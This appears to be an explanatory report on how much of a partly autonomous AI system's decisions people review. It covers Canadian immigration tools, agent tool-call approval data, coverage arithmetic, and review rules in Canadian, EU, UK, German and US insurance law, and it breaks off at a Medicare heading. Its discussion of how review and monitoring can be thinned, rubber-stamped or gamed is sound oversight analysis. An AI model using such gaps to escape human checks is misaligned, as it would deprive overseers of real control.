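# Human review coverage for partly autonomous AI decisions

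## What it means to require human review of a share of AI decisions

Human review coverage is the share of an AI system's decisions that a person examines. When a system acts alone on some cases and needs a person for others, someone has to decide how many decisions people will review, which ones, and whether the review happens before or after a decision takes effect. A rule that sets only the number of reviews can leave the most dangerous decisions unexamined.

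Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), runs such a system for visitor records, which temporary residents apply for from inside the country. According to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, the tool approves the eligibility of the most routine applications by itself and sends all others to an officer, who assesses eligibility by hand. The tool cannot refuse anyone, and for every application an officer then runs the security and criminal checks and makes the final decision, which may overturn the tool's eligibility finding. Officers wrote some of the tool's rules, and machine learning produced others from the department's past files. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a briefing note for the minister, also describes models approving straightforward cases and officers making all refusals.

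Most of the subject's terms apply to this system. It has intermediate autonomy, meaning that the AI's decision (here, the eligibility finding) takes effect without a person's involvement in some cases but not all. The tool escalates non-routine applications, meaning that it hands them to a person to decide. Escalation is also a form of targeted review, in which people look at cases because a rule, a score or the AI itself has marked them as risky.

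IRCC uses another kind of check on its similar models for visitor visas. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) mentions that "a certain percentage" of the applications that the system selects for automatic approval go to full human review instead, to test whether the system is working properly. IRCC did not give the percentage or say how the applications are picked. If they are picked at random, their error rate estimates the error rate of all the automatic approvals.

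A review floor is a minimum review rate, often 100%, for a named class of decision. It applies even when the general sampling rate is lower. IRCC's policy that officers make every refusal works much like a 100% floor for refusals. In this report, a decision is routine if no floor applies to it, even if the decision is hard. IRCC uses "routine" differently, to mean easy.

### What counts as one decision

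The same amount of human review can produce different coverage percentages, depending on what counts as one decision. An officer takes part in every visitor-record application, so if each application is one decision, coverage is 100%. Suppose, as an invented example, that the tool approves eligibility in 60 of every 100 applications and officers reopen none of those findings. If only the eligibility finding counts as a decision, coverage is 40%. If eligibility and admissibility count as separate decisions, officers examine 140 of 200, or 70%.

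IRCC's tools differ in how much of an application they decide. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists tools that approve only eligibility, one that approves only the sponsor's part of a refugee sponsorship, and an electronic travel authorization process that fully automates the approval of some applications. Those automatically approved applications have no human reviewer, whatever unit is used to count reviews.

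Other fields also have difficulty defining a single decision. Pilot programs in Utah have handed prescription renewals to AI, and a patient's request to renew five drugs at once could count as one decision or five. Similarly, if a person checks one of a dozen billed items in an insurance claim, that could count as reviewing the whole claim or a twelfth of it.

The problem is worst for software agents, which are AI systems that act through tools, for example by running code or sending messages. One can count single actions ("tool calls"), turns (the work an agent does from when it starts until it stops) or whole sessions. If an agent makes 50 tool calls in a session and the user approves only the last one, which sends an email, coverage is 2% by tool call and 100% by session.

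Published figures use several of these units. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) draws on data from the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and on about a million tool calls made through the interface that outside developers use. In Claude Code, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no manual approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Among the outside tool calls, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. The two sets of figures can't be subtracted from each other because they measure different things in different products. The 73% is not a coverage figure as defined here, because having a human in the loop "in some way" is much broader than having a person examine the action. Claude classified the tool calls, and Anthropic could not inspect the underlying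 data by hand.

The unit also affects what a sample contains. Anthropic notes that sampling by tool call over-represents deployments that take many steps, such as coding jobs with repeated file edits. If an organisation had to review a random 10% of its tool calls, its reviewers would therefore spend most of their time on the longest workflows, which may not be the most harmful. A sensible default unit is probably the smallest step that affects someone outside the system, such as sending an email, making a payment or renewing a prescription.

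### Review, monitoring and appeal

Prior review happens before a decision takes effect, and retrospective review happens afterwards. Manheim and Homewood (2025) make a similar distinction in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, reserving "control" for measures that act before or during operation to prevent failures and classing the later review and correction of wrong decisions as remedial oversight. Timing matters most when a decision is irreversible. If an agent sends a customer a damaging email on Monday, a reviewer who finds it on Friday can only apologise. When a decision is easy to reverse, a prompt retrospective check may be nearly as useful as prior review, without delaying the decision.

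Whether a review counts as prior or remedial can depend on where one draws the edge of the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with human quality control at the end. Managers can describe it as one system that includes a person, or as an automated system followed by a remedial check. For a coverage rule, the useful test is whether the decision has already reached the people it affects. By that test, the inspector does prior review if the goods have not shipped.

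Someone who monitors an AI system by watching a dashboard or waiting for alerts is supervising it, but may never review any particular decision. The usual labels for human oversight don't clearly separate monitoring from review. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, describe a "human-on-the-loop" arrangement in which an AI system processes most reports of non-serious adverse events in clinical trials and flags those it cannot handle, such as those with concerns about seriousness. People review the flagged reports and only monitor the others, so the share of reports they review depends on how many are flagged and can't be worked out from the label alone.

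In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, experienced users approve fewer actions in advance but interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as active monitoring and argues that good oversight requires being in a position to intervene, not approving every action. That may well be right for a programmer who is watching the work, but interruptions record only the moments when a person objected. A coverage rule needs a record of what the person looked at and let pass, and of what they never looked at.

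Officers can have the power to overturn an automated finding without ever reviewing it. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) analyses IRCC's published impact assessment of its visitor-visa system. Officers may revisit an automatic eligibility finding if they come across information that affects it, but they do not see the system's rules or its analysis. This keeps the software from swaying them, but it also means that the finding stands unexamined unless something else in the file prompts an officer to reopen it, even though a human makes the final decision on the application.

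A right of appeal covers even less. Jagannathan reports in *Canada says a human always decides your visa* that refused applicants can ask for reconsideration or go to court, but an immigration lawyer, Yameena Ansari, says that no formal mechanism exists for challenging the internal triage classification. Even with better procedures, appeals would rarely expose mistaken approvals. IRCC's tools only approve, and an applicant whom a tool wrongly finds eligible has no reason to appeal.

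Coverage measures only whether a person examined a case. Another lawyer in Jagannathan's report, Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, points to internal figures suggesting that officers spend under two minutes on each temporary resident application. Manheim and Homewood warn more generally of people whose job is to approve a predetermined result, which makes an automated process look as if it has oversight. Coverage does not measure the detection rate, which is the share of wrong decisions put before a reviewer that the reviewer recognises as wrong. A rule that raises coverage without adding staff may well lower the detection rate, because each case gets less time.

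### Scales of autonomy

Engineers have long placed such arrangements on scales. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) used ten levels, from a person doing everything to a machine doing the entire task alone. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses five, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The agent contacts an approver only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve, such as needing sign-off on a consequential action. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design choice separate from capability, since a developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every step. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses these levels to rate the risk of agents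 inside organisations. Intermediate autonomy corresponds most closely to the approver level, but that level does not determine what percentage of actions a person reviews. An approver examines 0.2% of actions if one in 500 counts as consequential, and 33% if one in three does. Feng and colleagues list how an agent can reliably identify consequential actions as an open question, so the percentage depends on a judgement that may be wrong.

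### Calculating coverage

To calculate overall coverage, divide the decisions into classes that do not overlap. Let $p_k$ be the share of all decisions that fall in class $k$, and $r_k$ the share of that class that people review. Then

$$C = \sum_k p_k r_k$$

Suppose a hypothetical system makes 1,000 decisions a week. People review all 20 irreversible decisions, all 180 others that the AI escalates, and a random 10% of the remaining 800, which are routine. Coverage is $0.02 \times 1 + 0.18 \times 1 + 0.80 \times 0.10 = 0.28$, or 28%.

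A flat rule, under which people review a random 28% of everything, has the same coverage and costs the same number of reviews. It spreads them very differently:

| Class | Decisions | Reviews under the class rules | Expected reviews under a flat 28% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | 20 | 20 | 5.6 |
| Escalated | 180 | 180 | 50.4 |
| Routine | 800 | 80 | 224 |
| Total | 1,000 | 280 | 280 |

Under the flat rule, people would review about 6 of the 20 irreversible decisions, and about 14 would take effect without review. The chance that a random 28% would include all 20 is less than one in 100 billion. An operator free to choose its own cases could review 280 routine decisions and no irreversible ones, and still report 28%. An overall percentage therefore does not guarantee review of a particular class of decision, which is the basic reason for adding review floors.

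Coverage can also change when the rules stay the same. If a new version of the model escalates 80 cases instead of 180, and the other 100 join the routine class, people review 20 + 80 + 90 = 190 decisions and coverage falls to 19%. The model may have improved and need less help, or it may have become overconfident, but the percentage is the same in both cases. An operator legally required to keep coverage at 28% would have to double its sampling of routine decisions, to 180 of 900.

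### The two jobs of review

People review AI decisions either to stop a particular error or to measure how often the system errs. IRCC sends complex applications to officers to stop errors, and diverts some automatic approvals to full review to measure how often errors occur. The same reviewers can do both, but the cases that suit one purpose are often a poor choice for the other.

Invented error counts for the 1,000 decisions illustrate the conflict. Suppose the AI is wrong in 1 of the 20 irreversible cases, 27 of the 180 escalated ones and 16 of the 800 routine ones. That makes 44 errors, a true rate of 4.4%. Suppose also that reviewers recognise every error they see. The class rules are then far better for stopping errors. They would find about 30 of the 44, because most errors are in the escalated class, while the flat 28% rule would find about 12.

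The 30 errors in 280 reviews under the class rules could be misread as an error rate of nearly 11% for the whole system. That is more than double the true rate, because the reviewed cases are disproportionately hard. The flat sample would give about 4.4% on average with no correction. The class rules can give the same figure only if the operator keeps the classes separate and weights each class's error rate by its share of decisions: $0.02 \times 5\% + 0.18 \times 15\% + 0.80 \times 2\% = 4.4\%$. The 2% error rate for routine decisions comes entirely from the 80 randomly chosen cases. Without them, the operator would know nothing about errors in 80% of decisions, however carefully people checked the other 200 cases.

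Those 80 reviews stop only one or two of the 16 errors. They are useful mainly for estimating the error rate, which works just as well if the reviewer looks a day after the decision takes effect. The 20 irreversible decisions, however, need human review before they take effect.

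## How laws and policies state the requirement

Most rules on human review do not specify what percentage of decisions a person must review. Some reserve a class of decisions for people. Others require "meaningful" human involvement, or only that someone be able to oversee the system, and a few require officials to check a sample without giving its size. Suppose a benefits office uses AI to decide 10,000 applications a month. Depending on the wording of the rule, the office may have to involve a person in all 10,000 or in none. Under most wordings, it could nominally comply while its staff examine very little.

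### A person must decide every case in a class

Canada's federal departments must follow the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which sorts automated systems into four impact levels. Level I decisions have little or no impact, and any impact is usually brief and reversible. Level II impacts are moderate and short-term, Level III impacts are high and can be hard to reverse, and Level IV impacts are very high and often irreversible. Under the directive's 2023 text, a system at Level I or II may decide without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision, and the process must include specific points where people can intervene. If the benefits office were a Canadian federal department, the directive would require no human decisions at Level II and 10,000 a month at Level III.

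The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Its draft amendments, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the divide between Levels II and III but tightened the rules for both the lower and higher levels. At the lower levels, people would take part in quality assurance and be able to override the system. At the higher levels, they would have to review its decisions or recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness, as well as make the final decision. Departments would also record human overrides and use the records to find and fix problems. The adopted version numbers some sections differently from the draft, so its wording may differ too.

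Departments work out the impact level themselves with a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The instructions for the tool, dated May 2026, still describe human involvement as increasing with the level. The questionnaire has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points, and a system reaches Level III at 51% of that total. Another 41 questions cover safeguards such as consultation and audit trails. If a department earns at least 80% of the points for safeguards, it deducts 15% from its risk score.

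That deduction can determine whether anyone reviews the cases. Suppose the benefits system scores 95 risk points, or 56%, which is Level III. If the office earns 62 of the 77 points for safeguards, its risk score falls to about 81, or 48%, and the system drops to Level II. A person then no longer has to make the final decision, even though a wrong refusal would hurt an applicant just as much. Departments are also instructed to pick the lowest-scoring answer to any question they cannot answer, so a department that knows little about its system's risks may get a lower level than one that has studied them.

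Departments must publish their assessments, so they can't manipulate the score entirely in private. From Level II upwards, at least one outside expert must also review the system, and the draft amendments would extend that review to the assessment itself. One published assessment, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, put a tool that helps to prioritise active claims at Level I, where the directive did not require direct human involvement.

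A more basic limitation is that the level applies to the whole system. A Level II benefits system might mostly handle small payments that staff can easily correct, but occasionally cut off someone's only income. The directive's human-involvement rule sets no minimum for human review of those few decisions, because it does not separate them from the rest.

Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies even if an officer makes the final decision, as long as the system contributes a score, a summary or a recommendation. It does not apply to the Canada Revenue Agency or the armed forces, or to systems that departments acquired before April 2020 and have not significantly modified since.

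At Level III, the quickest way to comply is to have officers approve whatever the system proposes. Spending two minutes on each of the 10,000 applications takes about 333 hours of officers' time a month, while spending 20 minutes takes about 3,333. Either way, a person makes the final decision, as the 2023 text requires. The draft requires officers to check decisions for accuracy, which would be harder to claim after two minutes, although it doesn't set a minimum time either. Several US state laws on health-insurance denials also reserve a class of decisions for people, specifically clinicians.

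### Meaningful involvement, with no number

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. The Dutch data protection authority's draft guidance, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), defines a decision as "solely automated" if it involves no meaningful human intervention. An EU benefits office must therefore involve a person meaningfully in each significant decision unless an exception applies.

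The Canadian directive still covers a system when an officer makes the final decision, but under the GDPR, meaningful human involvement takes the decision outside Article 22. This gives operators a reason to add a person who does as little as possible. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warned in 2019 that rubber-stamping by a human doesn't take a decision outside Article 22.

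Article 22 sets no review percentage, but it seems to leave little room for sampling. If the benefits office checks a random 10% of its 10,000 decisions before sending them out, the other 9,000 are still solely automated. Likewise, if the AI escalates difficult applications and decides the easy ones alone, the easy decisions are still solely automated, however carefully staff review the difficult ones. The law firm Burges Salmon raises this problem for credit scoring and content moderation, where many large systems work by automated triage. An operator whose system has intermediate autonomy will usually need an exception for the decisions no one reviews, or an argument that they aren't significant.

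An operator also can't always choose which step counts as the decision. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender relies heavily on the score. A bank employee's signature on the loan refusal may therefore come too late to count as human review of that decision. De Cooman discusses the ruling as a question of how to define a decision when profiling happens in several stages.

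The UK has since moved away from the EU rule. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaces Article 22 in UK law and defines a solely automated decision as one made with no meaningful human involvement. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Act largely removes the general ban on making significant decisions this way. The ban remains for decisions based even partly on special category data, such as information about health or ethnicity. The ICO's *Human review* guidance confirms that the Act's data protection provisions are now in force.

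The safeguards that replace the ban let people learn how the operator reached the decision, make representations, contest the outcome and obtain human intervention from someone with the authority and competence to change it. Hogan Lovells, another law firm, distinguishes human *involvement*, which happens while the decision is being made, from human *intervention*, which happens after a solely automated decision. For many UK decisions, the law has in effect replaced review before the decision with review afterwards, on request.

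The effect on coverage could be large. A UK office that decides disability claims uses health data, so the stricter rule still applies. An office that awards housing grants based only on income and address could let its AI decide all 10,000 applications. If 2% of applicants contested the result, people would review 200 decisions, nearly all of them refusals.

#### How regulators test for "meaningful"

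Because the law gives no number, regulators look at the reviewer and the conditions of the work. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), recommends examining the reviewer's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. The Dutch authority published its final guidance in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, assessors have to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm leaves out. Even a senior officer would fail that test if they saw only the AI's score and a button to confirm it.

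The ICO expects organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload and to log every override with the reasons for it. The caseload requirement is probably the easiest to meet only on paper. An office could hire qualified reviewers with full power to reverse the AI's decisions and then send each of them 400 cases a day. Every decision would have a human reviewer, but an eight-hour day without breaks would allow only 72 seconds per case, too little time to use that power. The ICO gives no figure for a manageable caseload, so an auditor would have to judge it from the difficulty of the work.

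The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists mistaken assumptions about oversight, including that human operators have the authority to decide and that they have suitable ways to override the system. A later EDPS checklist (2026) recommends performance indicators for oversight, such as the error detection rate and the frequency of overrides, with regular reports to management.

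An organisation needs both indicators because the override rate is ambiguous by itself. Suppose reviewers overturn 1% of the AI's decisions, always correctly. The AI might be wrong in 1% of cases, with reviewers catching every error, or in 4% of cases, with reviewers catching only a quarter of them. The log of overrides would look the same. To tell the two apart, the organisation needs an independent way of knowing which decisions were wrong, such as a second, more thorough check of a random sample. The ICO also suggests "mystery shopping", in which testers supply deliberately misleading information to see whether the reviewer's input is meaningful.

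The UK test may become more specific. The law firm Kennedys, in *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*, advises organisations to watch for secondary legislation that defines "meaningful" involvement. For now, an operator has to show that its reviewers could have changed the result and had a fair chance to see why they should, and a review rate alone does not establish either point.

### A duty to make oversight possible

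Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as set out in a guide by Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025), requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine proposes. The Act separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent people.

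None of this requires anyone to review a given share of decisions. The benefits office could appoint one trained overseer, give her a dashboard and a stop button, and let the AI decide all 10,000 applications. Her review coverage would be 0% unless she opened a case. The main obstacle in Article 14 is that oversight must be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context. A regulator could argue that a dashboard is too little for decisions about people's income, but neither side could cite a figure from the article. The GDPR applies alongside the AI Act, so the office would still need an exception to its Article 22.

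AESIA's guide, which is not legally binding, says that human intervention in every decision cycle is often neither possible nor desirable. It recommends stricter verification and governance where people can exercise less oversight. One of its examples is a smart insulin pump that proposes the wrong dose because a faulty device has misread the patient's blood. If the patient takes that dose without a doctor checking it, their health suffers. A stop button would help only if someone noticed the fault before the injection.

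Article 14 contains one strict review rule, which covers remote biometric identification (identifying people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on camera with a watchlist). No one may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are among the areas where a false match could do the most harm.

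Even without the waiver, the rule covers only matches that someone wants to act on. Suppose a system compares 50,000 faces with a watchlist and reports 20 matches. Before acting on all 20, the operator needs 40 checks, two for each match. Coverage is 100% if we count each match as a decision, but 0.04% if we count each face. Nobody has to look at the other 49,980 faces, so the check can prevent wrongful stops but can't find people whom the system missed. An operator could also reduce the second check to a formality by showing the second person the first person's answer and asking for a signature. The word "separately" counts against that practice, though Article 14 does not specify how to keep the two judgements independent.

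These duties do not apply yet. Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The listed uses include public benefits and remote biometric identification.

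### A duty to sample, with no number

German tax law comes closer to a complete rule for intermediate autonomy. Tax offices may issue some assessments entirely by machine, an approach that the Chaos Computer Club's *Einsatz von Risikomanagement-Systemen im Vollzug des Steuerrechts*, an expert statement to the parliament's finance committee, examined while the law was still a bill. Section 88(5) of the German Fiscal Code lets the offices use automated risk management systems to decide which returns need a closer look, and it sets minimum conditions for them:

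- Random selection must send a sufficient number of cases to officials for comprehensive review.
- Officials must examine the matters that the system flags as needing review.
- Officials must be able to pick cases for comprehensive review themselves.
- The tax authorities must regularly check whether the system is meeting its aims.

The conditions make up for one another's weaknesses. Flagging directs officials to returns that look wrong by the system's criteria, and random selection can reveal errors that those criteria miss. Officials can also choose returns using local knowledge that no one has yet built into the software, such as a suspicion about a particular trade. A randomly selected return gets a comprehensive review, while for a flagged return the official only has to examine the flagged matter, such as one unusually large deduction.

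The weak point is the word "sufficient" (*hinreichend*), because the section does not specify what the sample must be sufficient for. Under the same rule, the benefits office could set its flagging threshold so high that officials saw only 50 of 10,000 applications, plus five chosen at random. Even if 2% of all its decisions were wrong, a random sample of five would contain no errors about 90% of the time. Officials might be allowed to choose further cases but have no time to do so.

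Outsiders would struggle to notice, because section 88(5) also forbids publishing details of the risk management system if doing so could endanger uniform and lawful taxation. Secrecy makes sense for the flagging criteria, because a taxpayer who knew that the system flagged deductions above €5,000 could claim €4,900. It makes less sense for the random sampling rate, because knowing the rate does not tell anyone how to avoid selection. A very low published rate might still tempt some people to cheat, but a tax office could respond by raising it.

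Reviewing a respectable sample need not take many staff. Hanno Kube, a tax law scholar, notes in his slides that officials often have less than 20 minutes to check an employee's return (Kube 2021, in *Steuer 4.0*). At 20 minutes each, checking a million returns would take about 333,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 200 officials. Checking a random 1% of them would take about 10,000 hours, or a year's work for six or seven people, even if each review were comprehensive and lasted an hour.

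Other policies also leave the sample size open. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) normally requires a responsible person to confirm that an AI output is correct and fit for use before its release. Sampling may be enough for repetitive batch work, such as AI-assisted text recognition on scanned documents. Many agencies can also rely on approvals they already use, such as signing off a document or closing a ticket. An employee who spot-checks three pages of a 5,000-page batch and closes the ticket has arguably complied. The ICO goes a little further for tests of a system's accuracy. It expects organisations to document their sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable error. Organisations still choose the numbers, but an auditor can ask them to justify their choices.

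### A stated percentage

A few rules state a number. US laboratories must rescreen at least 10% of the cervical smears they read as negative, and federal reviewers must check at least half of the disability claims that US state agencies approve. Utah's prescription-renewal pilot uses a review rate of 5–10% at a later stage.

A required percentage is easier to audit than a requirement for "meaningful" or "sufficient" review, but an operator can meet it with very little work. Suppose the benefits office has to review 10% of its decisions, or 1,000 a month. If it may choose which ones, it can pick the shortest and simplest applications, and one employee spending 30 seconds on each could finish them in just over eight hours. To prevent this, a rule would also have to define what counts as one decision, how the operator selects cases and what the reviewer must examine.

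The GDPR, the AI Act and the German Fiscal Code do not set review percentages by level of autonomy. Canada's directive comes nearest. It in effect requires a human decision in 0% of cases at Levels I and II and in 100% at Levels III and IV, but these levels are based on impact rather than autonomy. Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy without assigning review percentages to them.

Such a table may not work well. A level of autonomy largely describes how often, and at what points, the AI acts without a person. Setting the review rate by level is therefore close to circular: a system would need little review because its operator had decided to give it little review. Two systems at the same level can also differ greatly in the harm their errors cause. An agent that renames files and an agent that stops benefit payments might both consult a person only when they get stuck, but the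 same review rate for both would be hard to justify.

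## Which decisions a person must review before they take effect

If review should depend on the harm that errors cause, a short calculation can show when prior review is worthwhile and why some classes of decision need a minimum level of review.

### When prior review pays

Let *p* be the chance that the AI's decision is wrong, *d* the detection rate, *L* the loss that a wrong decision causes and *c* the cost of one review. Prior review prevents the loss if the decision is wrong and the reviewer recognises the error, so it pays when

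$$p \times d \times L > c$$

Suppose the AI is wrong once in 1,000 decisions, reviewers recognise 80% of the errors they see, and a review costs $15. If a wrong decision costs $50,000, each review prevents an average loss of 0.001 × 0.8 × $50,000 = $40, compared with 16 cents if a wrong decision costs $200. Review before a decision takes effect breaks even when a wrong decision costs $18,750. If the AI were less accurate, review would be justified for smaller losses too. It would pay for itself on the $200 decisions if the AI got more than about 9% of them wrong.

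Retrospective review recovers only the fraction *r* of the loss that someone can still undo. It is worth *p* × *d* × *r* × *L*, plus the value of whatever the operator learns about the system's errors. If people can undo 90% of the $50,000 loss, retrospective review is worth $36 plus the value of that learning, which is nearly as much as prior review. If *r* is zero, sampling afterwards can't protect the person affected, however large the sample, though it may help the operator prevent similar losses for other people.

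The formula also shows why a floor is usually 100% and not, say, 40%. Suppose a class contains 500 of the $50,000 decisions. Each prior review gains $25 after costs, so reviewing half the class gains $6,250 and reviewing all of it gains $12,500. As long as the reviewers can keep up, reviewing the whole class gains the most. Each prior review of a $200 decision loses almost $15, so reviewing any of them just to stop errors loses money. The operator may still want to sample them to measure the error rate.

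The least certain number in the calculation is usually *p*, the true error rate. Review of a $50,000 decision is worth $4 if the rate is one in 10,000 and $400 if it is one in 100. Nobody knows the rate well when a system is new, and it can change with each version of the model. The size of the loss depends mostly on what the decision does, which people can judge in advance. That is a practical reason to set floors by severity and reversibility instead of by expected error rate. Legislators can also tell that a lost limb is far above the break-even point without giving it an exact dollar value.

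The formula counts the whole loss, whoever bears it, but an operator may count only its own share. If the operator bears a tenth of a $50,000 loss, review is worth only $4 to it, so it will skip the review. It may even gain from the mistake, as an insurer does when it wrongly refuses to pay for treatment. A regulator then has to set the minimum review requirement.

### How rules define the class

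Rule-makers usually rely on features of a decision that tend to accompany large or permanent losses, rather than calculating *L* or *r*. Canada's impact levels combine severity and reversibility in one score for a whole system. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), applies similar tests to software agents but lets an operator treat each type of action separately. Its risk factors include how well the field where the agent is used tolerates errors, whether the agent can change data or only read it, and whether people can easily reverse the changes.

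Dayos, an automation company in one of the framework's case studies, uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. It scored each type of request on how severe a mistake would be, how reversible it would be, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent resolves about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a cross-section of them biweekly. For another 30%, such as corrections to the company's accounting categories, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. The agent is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

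Whether a person can realistically review an action is a different kind of question from the other two, because being hard to check doesn't make an action safer. If a dangerous action is too fast or too complex for a person to check, the operator should keep the agent from taking it, as Dayos does with its riskiest requests.

The case study also shows how a test of reversibility can be too lenient. It treats all the automated requests as fully reversible, so that errors do no lasting damage, but some of them are requests for access. If the agent gives the wrong employee access to the payroll files, an engineer can revoke it after the next audit, but the employee may already have read everyone's salary. TinyFish, a software vendor, argues that an action isn't reversible just because it can be undone in principle. A better test is whether someone will notice the mistake in time, and whether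 undoing the action then undoes the harm. IMDA makes a related point about changes that trigger further obligations, such as a sale or a contract.

Time matters because *r* usually falls as the harm spreads. If a benefits system wrongly stops a payment ten days before the rent is due, a weekly retrospective check can recover nearly all of the loss, but a monthly check may come after the eviction notice. The decision might therefore need prior review if the office checks its work monthly, but not if it checks weekly.

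A decision that seems trivial may need prior review if it affects many people. Suppose an agent wants to change a fee setting, and a mistake would cost each of 10,000 customers $2. The total loss would be $20,000, so prior review is worth $16, about enough to cover its cost. A rule based only on the harm to each customer would allow the change without prior review.

### Laws that require a person to deny but not to approve

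In several US states, whether a person must review a decision depends on whether it approves or denies a request. Health insurers often require prior authorization, meaning a doctor must get the insurer's approval for a treatment before the insurer will pay for it. The insurer considers whether the treatment is medically necessary. *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan, 2026) cites a survey in which 84% of health insurers used AI or machine learning, mostly for this kind of work.

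California enacted its law, SB 1120, in September 2024, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024). Under the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), AI may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may do so, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The written denial sent to the doctor must include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible, which makes it harder for a clinician to sign denials in bulk anonymously.

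Whether AI in California may approve a request by itself is less clear. The ban covers only denials, delays and modifications, which suggests that automatic approval is lawful. However, the next sentence reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for clinicians, and an approval is arguably such a determination. The California Department of Insurance's guidance, *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), repeats both sentences without resolving the conflict. Another part of the statute supports allowing automatic approval, because it lets only clinicians deny or modify a request but refers to approvals by "health plan personnel" in general.

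RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) counts more than a dozen states with rules on AI in coverage decisions, seven of which passed laws in 2026. The rules' wording differs in ways that could matter in court. According to National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026), Iowa lets AI do the initial review of a request but not serve as the sole basis for denying, delaying or downgrading it, so a clinician there could apparently adopt an AI's recommendation to deny. From January 2027, Utah will require the person who denies a request to exercise independent medical judgement. According to the American Medical Association (AMA), Texas bans automated systems from making a denial "wholly or partly", so even an AI's recommendation to deny might be unlawful there.

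A one-sided rule also has to deal with decisions that fall between approval and denial. An insurer could approve 10 sessions of physiotherapy when the doctor asked for 20, or pay for a complex procedure at the rate for a simpler one. California covers the first case with the word "modify". The second is known as downcoding, and Indiana enacted a separate law on it in March 2026. Mondaq's *State Legislatures Consider Oversight Of Artificial Intelligence In Health Insurance Decisions* (2026) explains that an insurer there may not use AI alone to downcode a claim on medical grounds unless a person has first reviewed the patient's records.

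Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 requests a month. Its AI approves 8,500 and sends 1,500 to clinicians, who deny 900 and approve the rest. People then review 15% of all requests, including every denial. At 20 minutes each, the reviews take 500 hours. An Oklahoma bill, still pending in July 2026, would require a qualified person to review every determination, which would take more than 3,300 hours. But according to Mondaq, the bill wouldn't require those people to exercise independent judgement, so the extra hours might achieve little.

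The argument for reviewing only denials is that insurers already have a financial reason to catch wrongful approvals. A wrongful denial saves the insurer money and leaves the patient to pay for treatment or go without. Patients can appeal, but few do. In West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025), Josh Becker, the state senator who wrote SB 1120, cited Kaiser Family Foundation figures showing that US insurers denied more than 49 million claims in 2021 and that customers appealed fewer than 0.2% of them. Many of those denials were presumably over paperwork rather than medical necessity. But if wrongly denied patients appeal no more often than others, appeals correct fewer than 0.2% of wrongful denials, even if every appeal succeeds.

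The argument is weaker when a wrongful approval can hurt the patient. An unnecessary operation is as irreversible as a missed one, and a patient who wanted the operation won't appeal against its approval. An insurer can catch these errors only by reviewing some approvals as well. Wrongful approvals can also go unnoticed in approve-only systems such as the Canadian visa tools.

#### Medicare's version

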